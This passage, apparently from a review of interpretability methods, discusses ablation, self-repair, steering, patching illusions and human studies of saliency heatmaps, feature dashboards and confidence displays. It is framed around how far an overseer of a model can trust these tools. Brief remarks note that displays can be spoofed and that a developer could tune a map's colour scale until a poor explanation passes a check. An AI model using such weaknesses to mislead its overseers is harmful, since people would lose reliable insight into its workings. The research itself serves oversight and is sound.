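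Zeroing does not always mislead. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Performance dropped by 41% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36% when they were replaced with averages, compared with 6% for five random heads. An overseer can trust an effect more when both methods produce it.

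### When other components take over

Suppose a model answers correctly if either of two components finds a fact, and on one prompt both do. Ablating either component alone leaves the answer correct, so a table of single ablations lists each component's importance as zero. But if a researcher starts from a run in which neither found the fact, restoring one component makes the answer correct, and that component is credited with the whole effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, calls this overdetermination and treats it as the main weakness of causal methods.

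A model can also compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and could otherwise explain the compensation.

Normalization inside the model causes some of this repair. Suppose the final residual vector has a component of 6 towards the right answer, of which one head contributes 2, and a component of 8 in unrelated directions. Its length is 10, so dividing by the length gives the answer a component of 0.60. Removing the head lowers the 6 to 4, but it also shortens the vector to 8.94, so the normalized component is 0.45 instead of the 0.40 it would be if the length had stayed at 10. The measured drop is therefore about a quarter smaller than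 the head's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalization can respond to the change. Replacing the head's output with its output on a random input shrank the divisor on 91% of the examined tokens, and replacing it with zero shrank the divisor on all of them.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes two other sources of repair, found in Pythia-410M by removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

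Ablating components in groups can reveal what single ablations miss. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2-large's ability to continue repeated patterns. Ablating the five heads that most visibly did this removed 3.6% of the benefit the model gets from repetition, while ablating a connected group of 184 heads removed all of it. Ablating a control set of the same size, taken almost entirely from other heads in the same layers, removed only about 20%, so the number of heads ablated doesn't by itself explain the full loss.

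The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer questions about pictures that contradict what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases, ablating any one of the heads alone did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. Ablating a single head still cut the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so individual heads seemed unimportant partly because the effect was measured by counting changed answers.

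### Pushing a feature past its natural range

Steering can produce effects that a feature never has in ordinary use. Suppose a feature's strength runs from 0 to 8 on natural inputs, and a later neuron responds only when that strength exceeds 10. Steering the feature to 16 activates the neuron and changes the output, though no natural input would do so through this feature.

Researchers often steer strongly because weak effects are hard to see. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. They added or subtracted each feature at twice the highest strength they had recorded for it, at every token, so that a judge could read the effects consistently. A sparse feature's strength is never negative, and zero means the feature is absent. If its peak is 10, subtracting 20 leaves its direction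 at −10 or lower, which is well past removing the feature.

Steering with each of four features made the model drop the character it was playing and respond as the assistant again. Danilov and colleagues suspected that steering might only have garbled the instruction to play the role, so they also steered in conversations where the character had already replied. Three of the four features still brought back the assistant. This makes a garbled instruction a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the features cause such lapses when they are active at their natural strengths.

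### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching seems safer, because the new value comes from a real run. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a single direction can also create an unnatural state. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

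The third unit produces the output. The first varies with x but is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second could change the output but is dormant because its value is always zero.

A researcher patches along a direction v of length 1 by adding (p′ − p)v to h, where p and p′ are the strengths of v in the original run and the source run. Let x be 1 in the original run and 5 in the source run.

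| What the researcher patches | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second together, along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the combined direction works perfectly without changing the unit that carries the signal. The disconnected unit's activation differs between the runs, and the patch transfers this difference to the dormant unit.

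Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In the sentences about John and Mary, the model needs to track which name came first. The researchers used gradient descent to find two directions, each meant to reverse this information. One was in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction. For the block, this is the part that its output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read.

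| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's logit lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the block came from a part that cannot affect the output by itself. A similar search succeeded even when the block's weights were random, and the effect was stronger. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which every signal at a token has to pass through, and checking how a direction works as well as whether it changes the output.

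### The reply from Stanford

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method, and they regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the good direction in the small network, the third unit (0, 0, 1), also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

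That 20% depends on a normalization. The remaining part has a length of only 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected it to weaken the patch further. The hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But removing the disconnected part of the illusory direction leaves a vector that points the same way as this one, so the illusory direction passes too. The test can't separate good from bad directions in this network, although it gave very different results for the two in GPT-2.

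Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch in the block flipped only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection. The right name leads by 3.5 logits on average, which gives it a 97% chance against the other name. Removing 46.7% of that lead lowers the chance to about 87%, and three components with this effect could together flip the answer. A further objection is that, in a separate experiment on facts, each direction came from a single pair of facts and may only produce one fixed answer. This doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

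The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true mechanism, and that the block might contain two signals that normally cancel. They think such signals are unlikely, partly because random weights also work. A direction that reliably changes the model's behaviour is good enough for an overseer who only wants to change it, but patching the whole block gives better evidence of what the block does when nobody interferes.

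### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose an edit raises the logit of a refusal by 3 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 on another 30. The logit rises by 1.5 on average, but the edit makes the model less safe on those 30 prompts.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, gives two real cases. In one, a sparse feature seemed important for the John and Mary task as a whole but was involved in only one sentence pattern. In the other, steering a model's answers about gun rights raised the average smoothly, but a significant share of individual answers moved the opposite way. The author recommends reporting the variance with the mean, and warns that searching for subgroups until the variation disappears can turn up chance patterns.

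Joshi and colleagues point out that an average over prompts supports a claim about what an edit does across similar prompts, but doesn't show which activation would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request. Investigators often need to know this after an incident.

### Controls for size and chance

The measured effect of an intervention means little without the effect of a comparable intervention elsewhere in the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks the attention heads of a model trained on single-cell data by how well they match known gene regulation. Ablating 20 random heads slightly worsened the model's predictions of how cells respond to perturbations. Ablating the top-ranked heads had less effect, so their match to known gene regulation was weak evidence of their importance.

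Random components also need to match the tested components in size. Removing 16 perpendicular features of strength 5 changes an activation by a length of 20, while removing 16 of strength 1 changes it by only 4. Wang, Wang and colleagues controlled for this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which tests whether a model's written reasoning uses the same sparse features as its direct answer. They removed the shared features from the direct run and measured the drop in the answer's probability. As controls, they removed an equal number of random features and, separately, other features chosen so that the total change had a matching length. Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features had clear effects, while the controls had effects close to zero.

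Removing the features with the largest activations had a slightly greater effect than removing the same number of shared features, so a list sorted by activation size would have pointed to features that mattered. Scores for the similarity of the two runs were much less useful. Cases with above-median similarity had above-median effects 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Matching the size of interventions makes a comparison fair, but it can move a component away from its natural strength, as in the equal-sized swaps of J-space parts. A researcher can check for this with a dose-response curve, increasing the change in steps and marking the range that occurs in ordinary text. For the neuron that responds only above 10, the curve would stay flat up to the natural maximum of 8.

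An untrained network provides a different kind of baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and computing

p = (1 + n)/(B + 1)

where n is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 0.048.

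The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on copies of the model with random weights. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it comes from the words themselves and survives random processing. Comparing against random weights isolates what training added. The paper recommends the same comparison for interventions, where Makelov and colleagues found a direction even with random weights.

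### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Readers can judge these problems only if a study states what its method assumes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism in the same kind of network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results incomparable.

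In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten prominent papers stated their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measured change to support a claim about a mechanism. For patching, one such condition is that the patch does not activate a dormant route.

| What the audit looked for | Papers out of 10 |
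|---|---|
| A section on identification assumptions | 0 |
| A partial discussion of them | 6 |
| A test that could have refuted an assumption | 0 |
| A partial check of how sensitive the results were | 3 |
| A performance score used in place of assumptions, fully or partly | 8 |

The study by Makelov and colleagues was one of the two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart. Lin and Liu chose the sample by hand, and one person coded it, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. An extension to 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as a partial discussion.

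Lin and Liu ask authors to include a section where they state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one or say what would refute it, and explain what would change if it were false. Without that section, readers have to work out which of these faults could have produced the result, though the result may still be right.

### When a display and an intervention disagree

If a display shows a large value for a head but ablating the head doesn't change the answer, how much this counts against the display depends on the model's redundancy. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a group of heads determines an answer, then finds that no single ablation changes it. With the 85.5% rate of hidden effects measured in Qwen-VL 7B, the chance falls only to 46%. With PaliGemma's rate of 35.3%, it falls to 26%. The overseer would learn more from ablating the whole group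 than from any number of single ablations.

The opposite conflict, in which a component has a small displayed value but a large measured effect, is stronger evidence against a display. Redundancy can't explain this conflict, but spoofing, an intervention that is too large, or a dormant pathway can. The evidence against the display is good when removing the component at its natural size produces the effect, different replacement values give similar results, and equally large changes elsewhere have much smaller effects.

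If the effect appears only beyond the natural range, the display may be accurate for ordinary use. The result could still matter to an overseer who expects attacks, because an unusual input might activate a pathway that ordinary text doesn't. The overseer would have to search for such inputs, since steering alone can't show that any exist.

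## How people read heatmaps and feature pictures

A misleading display does harm only if it changes what someone believes or does. Researchers can test for this by studying readers, but not by experimenting on models. Studies of readers measure three different outcomes: whether people perceive the displayed values correctly, whether the display helps them understand the model, and whether they make better decisions with it. A new design can clearly change what people perceive without changing their decisions.

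### Rating the importance of a coloured word

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read a very simple display. Fifty people recruited online each saw 150 sentences from reviews, with each word's background colored on a scale from white to red. They were told that a redder background meant the word had more influence on a model that judged the review's sentiment. In each sentence, they rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7, for a total of 7,500 ratings.

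The researchers coloured the words using random scores instead of a model's output, and drew new scores for each participant, so the colours had no systematic connection with a word's length, meaning or position. If people's ratings depended only on colour, none of those properties should help to predict them.

To check this, the researchers fitted a generalized additive mixed model. It treats each rating as a position on a hidden continuous scale, which thresholds divide into the seven possible answers. The position is a sum:

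hidden rating = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the participant and the sentence

Each f is a smooth curve estimated from the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The adjustments account for differences such as one person's habit of giving high ratings. A flat curve for word length would mean that length doesn't affect the ratings of words that are otherwise alike.

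Colour had by far the strongest effect. Its test statistic was 729, and no other curve's exceeded 5. So participants treated a strong colour as a sign of importance, even though the scores were random. This supports the premise that readers take displayed size as importance, but only for people who have been told to read the display that way and know nothing else about the model.

Other factors affected the ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ones. Ratings rose over the session. A word's rating also depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence, so a word in the same shade of red seemed less important when other words were redder. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because it was paler than the words around it.

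Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 new English-speaking participants and real scores from Integrated Gradients.

| Property with a significant effect on ratings | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
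| Time in the session | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the colour in the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Word position, capital letters, grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Some of these shifts may reflect people's beliefs about models rather than errors of perception. Participants were rating importance to the model, so a person who gave a bright red full stop a 3 may have seen the colour correctly but doubted that any model would rely on a full stop. Such beliefs could also explain the effect of sentiment, but they do not explain the effect of word length well, because that effect disappeared when the researchers changed the display.

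### What bars and corrected colours repaired

In the study with Integrated Gradients, each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with a bar for each word, and 50 with corrected colours. The bars took up the same space for short and long words and had a fixed scale from 0 to 1. To correct the colours, the researchers used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. They then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words redder, in small steps.

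With bars, word length no longer affected the ratings. Its effect with colours more likely came from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word than from a belief that long words matter more to a model, since participants would presumably have held that belief with bars too. The corrected colours removed the drift over the session but replaced the original effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting.

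Neither repair removed most of the other biases. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to stop people from judging each word relative to the rest of the sentence, because people can compare a bar with the fixed ends of its scale, but the effect of rank remained. Similarly, a common scale for saliency maps keeps the information that separate scaling discards, but readers who judge each value against others in the same picture may not use it.

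The display also affected the ratings overall. Participants rated words as less important with bars than with ordinary colours, and as more important with corrected colours. There is no true rating to compare these with, so the study can't show which level is right.

### The colour of the next word

A follow-up by Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), tested whether the colour of "New" affects how important "York" seems. They showed 150 sentences from Wikipedia to 100 people and described the model as a fact checker. The analysis included 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among the parts of its input.

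With random scores, a redder word on the left made a moderately coloured word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase. If they didn't, a redder neighbour on either side made the word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead. The researchers suspect this is because the SHAP scores of adjacent words are related.

The neighbour effects are small. In the experiment with random scores, the test statistic was 581 for the word's own colour and 1.5 for the strongest neighbour effect. Two of the three significant neighbour effects only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). The side also changed between the two experiments, which is another reason not to rely on the details. Jacovi and colleagues describe the result as a proof that such an influence exists in a plausible setting. The evidence is firmer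 for the earlier findings on word length and time in the session, which the follow-up reproduced with both kinds of scores.

The paper also contains an accidental example of false prominence. There was no evidence that a neighbour on the right affects ratings within phrases (p = 0.58), but one of the plots seems to show this effect. Each plot has its own colour scale, and a footnote warns that this scaling inflates minimal differences.

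### When a map seems to cover the object

Overseers often use a saliency map to check whether an image classifier relied on the right object. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied how the display affects this judgement. They made Grad-CAM maps for photographs and showed 60 to each of 90 participants. Thirty participants saw the maps as heatmaps, thirty as contour lines, and thirty as masks, which show only the pixels above a threshold.

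Participants saw each map as a grid of nine versions that differed only in display settings, such as the mask's threshold or the ends of the heatmap's colour scale. They selected every version they thought captured the object faithfully. On average, they selected 3.6 versions when the map extended well beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object.

All nine versions came from the same scores, but the settings significantly affected which ones people accepted. In heatmaps, the lower end of the colour scale mattered most, because raising it hides weak scores and shrinks the coloured region. When that region extended too far, people preferred settings that trimmed it. A developer who adjusts the scale until a map looks convincing could therefore make a poor map pass the check.

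The type of display mattered more for maps that fitted the object better. The researchers measured fit as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they covered. When this ratio rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. Participants seem to have used the shading to discount faint regions, which they couldn't do with a mask. But the shading also made them more lenient. For maps that extended too far, they accepted 3.9 heatmaps on average, compared with 2.6 masks.

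### Confident answers at chance level

A reader can see a heatmap accurately and still learn nothing about the model. For *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) recruited 455 people online, showed each of them 16 photographs with heatmaps, and asked them to judge whether the classifier's prediction was right. Each person saw maps from one of three methods, in three colour schemes: blue-white-red, Coolwarm, and Cividis, which is designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies.

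Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73%. If the reported error rates count "the prediction is right" as the positive answer, participants accepted 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. The maps therefore barely helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

The paper's report that the colour scheme didn't affect performance is weak evidence that colour schemes don't matter. Within each scheme, the published tests compare participants who reported a visual impairment with those who didn't, but they don't compare the schemes with each other. Performance was also near chance, so a bad colour scheme couldn't have lowered it much.

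The 78 participants with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but reported lower confidence and more effort. The confidence gap was larger with Cividis than with blue-white-red, the opposite of what Cividis's designers intended. However, the larger gaps have higher p-values than the smaller ones, even though the stated group sizes are the same. Those comparisons may have used fewer people than stated or contain an error, so the ranking of the colour schemes is uncertain.

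### Predicting an intervention from a feature picture

A feature picture is a synthetic image that shows what a unit of an image classifier responds to. The usual method starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts it to maximize the unit's activation. The result can give a vivid impression of the unit's role, but it shows an extreme case, much as strong steering does.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether feature pictures help people predict how an intervention changes a unit's activation. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. For most units, they performed close to or just above chance. The pictures gave them no more causal understanding than much simpler aids did.

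Newer feature pictures are easier to recognise. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) asked 58 people to rate pictures for how well they matched a word or a set of real images, and to label other pictures in their own words. Pictures made with their method got higher ratings than the alternatives, and people's labels for them were closer in meaning to the true category. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

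This study measured recognition, not prediction. VITAL also builds each picture to match the internal statistics of real reference images, such as photographs of zebras for the category "zebra". A person may therefore recognise a zebra partly because the method used photographs of zebras. To find out whether the clearer pictures also improve causal understanding, researchers would need to compare people with and without them on a task such as the one with covered photographs.

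### Technical readers

People with technical training have this problem too. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey, apparently the one by Kaur and colleagues (2020), in which a large proportion of data scientists trusted explanation tools too much, especially when the tools were widely used. The review adds that people tend to take plots from tools such as SHAP at face value, and that developers more readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe about their model. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) also cites evidence that data scientists misuse and over-rely on these tools.

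In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, about half of whom had never used saliency maps. Each person saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes. For each of 12 categories, they looked at three example maps, estimated how often the classifier was right, and predicted which of six other images it would classify correctly.

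| Method | Average error in the estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures, but significantly better than guided backpropagation only for estimating accuracy. These differences were small compared with the remaining errors. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of the participants agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but their estimates were still about 20 points off.

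The groups didn't differ in their trust in the maps or their satisfaction with them. Participants trusted guided backpropagation as much as Grad-CAM, although Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's pictures hardly changed when random weights replaced the learned ones. Mathematical scores were no better as a guide to usefulness. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven common metrics, and better scores on several metrics were associated with worse estimates.

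The study by Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so it can compare the methods with one another but can't show that any of them helps. The classifier, ResNet-50, is right on about three quarters of the photographs in the dataset the images came from. If the selected images were typical, a person predicting the classifier's result on each image could have always answered "correct" and been wrong only about 25% of the time, less often than any of the three groups.

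### Decisions with and without a map

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) gives the broadest evidence on decisions. It reviews 68 studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared people who had maps with people who didn't. The maps improved performance in 26 of those 47 studies, worsened it in 14, and had no effect in 33. The counts overlap because one study can find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They also don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance.

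The results depended heavily on what people had to do:

| Task | Usual effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a model relies on a wrong clue | Helpful |
| Learning to distinguish similar categories, with maps as feedback | Helpful |
| Understanding why a model confuses two similar categories | Not helpful |
| Classifying everyday photographs | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying difficult images, including medical scans | Usually no benefit |

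Müller explains the pattern by noting that a map shows where the relevant parts of the image are, which helps if the model relies on the wrong part of the image. But if a model confuses two species of fox, the maps for right and wrong answers can look almost the same, because both highlight the fox.

Maps also tended to make people agree with the model, including when it was wrong. In one study, they made people agree more with low-confidence predictions and less with high-confidence ones. In another, they led physicians to see disease in normal images. A highlight in the right place may make a prediction look justified even when the prediction is wrong.

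Müller concludes that the explanation method and the quality of the map had surprisingly little effect on performance. Although 18 of the 27 studies that compared different versions of saliency maps found a difference, the differences were most prominent when participants saw only the parts of an image that a map had selected. In that setup, the method determined what participants could see. Several studies with more ordinary tasks found no difference. For example, people judged the ages of faces as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones.

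Some exceptions matter to an overseer. In one study, Grad-CAM helped people report whether a model relied on an artefact in its data, but people using Integrated Gradients performed at chance. In another study, radiologists looked for bone fractures with different versions of a map. The more experienced ones did better with finely detailed maps, and the less experienced ones did better with ordinary heatmaps than with a red and blue scheme that marked whether a fracture was present. So there may be no single best design, even within one profession.

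### Why better perception may not improve decisions

The design of a display clearly affects what people perceive, but it affects their performance much less. One reason is that a change in perception is often too small to change a decision. Suppose an auditor rejects a loan model if the applicant's postcode seems more important than their income, and a new colour scale raises the postcode's perceived importance from 3 to 4 out of 7. The auditor's decision changes if the perceived importance of income is 3.5, but not if it is 6.

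Another reason is that perception studies collect many graded ratings, which can reveal small shifts, while performance studies usually count right and wrong answers, which are much noisier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 37% and 40%, a study needs about 4,100 judgements per group, even if all of them are independent. Kares and colleagues collected about 4,000 per group and did detect a difference of this size. A smaller study would probably have missed it, so some of the studies in Müller's review that found no effect may have missed a small one.

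The display may also lack information that the task requires, which no colour scale can supply. Müller found that adding information about what the model had detected in the highlighted regions, such as similar images from the data, was more helpful than a standard map alone in every study that combined the two.

Per-image scaling is most likely to mislead when two maps have the same pattern but very different totals, like the two chest X-rays with peaks of 0.9 and 0.009. The experiments by Schuff and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Labarta and colleagues, and Kares and colleagues didn't test that comparison, so their results don't rule out an effect of scaling. Researchers could easily test it by showing people both maps, with separate scales for one group and a common scale or printed totals for another, and asking which diagnosis has more support.

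### Dashboards of sparse features

Auditors of language models increasingly use newer displays, but there seems to be little controlled evidence on how people read them. For sparse features, the closest study is a pilot in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). They built SAEfarer, a dashboard for models that sort texts into categories, and tested it with five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders. After a tutorial and practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring a model that classifies news articles.

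The SAEfarer dashboard has 6,144 features, so it ranks them. One ranking uses a feature's error rate, which is the share of articles activating the feature that the model misclassifies. This is another normalization that discards size. A feature active in four articles, three of them misclassified, has an error rate of 75% and ranks above one with 300 errors in 1,000 articles. The dashboard also shows how often each feature is active, so a careful reader can notice the difference in the number of articles.

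The students generally found the rankings clear and helpful, but they had trouble with the examples. By default, the dashboard shows short snippets around the words that activate a feature most strongly. These often had too little context to show what the feature represented. When a user pasted a snippet into the dashboard's test box, the feature could respond differently, because the rest of the article also affects the activation. Several students asked to see the whole text. Without it, they couldn't tell whether an apparent mistake came from the model or from a wrong label in the data.

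The pilot shows which problems the students noticed. It had no comparison group and didn't measure whether their conclusions about the model were right, so it doesn't show which mistakes they made without noticing.

The examples shown for a feature could mislead readers about how reliably it activates. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features respond to newly generated texts that resemble their known examples. Eight features scored above 0.9 on an automated test of how interpretable their examples were, but none of the new texts activated them. For three of the eight, the cause may have been how the new texts began. An overseer who sees only the examples learns what was present when the feature was active, but not how often the feature misses the same thing elsewhere. An inactive "dangerous request" feature would therefore be poor evidence that a request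 is safe.

It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled test of how people read attribution graphs (diagrams of how a model's features contribute to one another and to its output) or readouts from the logit lens and its successors.

### From lay readers to expert auditors

At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople as participants, while about 9% used experts in the subject of the images and 6% used AI experts. Whether a result also applies to an auditor depends on what probably caused it.

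Biases that come from vision probably carry over to AI experts, who also see a larger patch of colour on a longer word and also have no fixed meaning for a colour without a reference point. The size of the bias may differ, because ratings changed as participants read more sentences. They kept changing over 150 sentences in the English study and levelled off about halfway through the German one, so someone who reads such displays every day may have settled into a different habit.

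Experts could over-rely on saliency maps as much as laypeople do, or more. In a realistic bug-finding task in Müller's review, people with more AI expertise relied on the maps more than people with less. Some experts stopped searching after a few examples seemed to confirm a problem. In a simple image classification task, AI experts gained no more from the maps than laypeople did.

The poor results for classifying images are less relevant to auditors, who usually look for faults in the model, because maps have helped most with that kind of task. Auditors can also open the raw values or run an intervention, which most participants in these studies couldn't do. The studies don't show how often experts do either when a display already looks convincing.

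## How people read displayed confidence

A figure such as 97% looks less ambiguous than a coloured patch, but readers still have to decide how far to act on it. Studies of that decision measure trust, reliance and appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as the behaviour of following its advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

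Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. An auditor who accepts every answer relies on the model completely and accepts 20 wrong answers. A second auditor accepts 75 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, and so relies on the model less but more appropriately. Both might give the same trust rating on a questionnaire.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Changes to the advice or its presentation improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, who have less training than a professional auditor.

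### Learning what a percentage means

A poorly calibrated percentage does less harm if readers learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people recruited online could do this. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence figure rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

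The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence meant something different in each:

| Group | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
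| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence as well as they learned to read the standard scale. The group with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

The reversed scale was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. To see what these people had failed to learn, the researchers fitted a formula to everyone's judgements:

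log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of displayed confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to the confidence figure. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. With those values, a person takes a displayed 10% to mean 29%, 50% to mean 65%, and 90% to mean 89%. People who mastered the reversed scale ended with a w of about −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a warning. Those who didn't ended with a w near zero on average, which means they had stopped using the figure.

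These results probably overstate how well people would learn from a real model. The confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.998 given the distributions the researchers used. Real models usually give a weaker signal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models' confidence typically reaches an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. With a signal this weak, many rounds would contradict the rule a person was trying to learn. Participants also got feedback after every judgement, whereas an auditor may never find out whether a particular answer was right.

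### Calibrating the number or exaggerating it

Developers can also change the number instead of waiting for readers to adapt. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, compared two ways of doing so. One was ordinary calibration. The other added a correction from prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The theory's weighting formula is

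weight = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used a γ of 0.71, an estimate from a survey of Americans. With that value, people act on a 97% chance as if it were about 90%. The correction approximately reverses the formula, so that the weight people give the displayed figure matches the calibrated probability:

| Calibrated probability | Figure on the screen after the correction |
|---|---|
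| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

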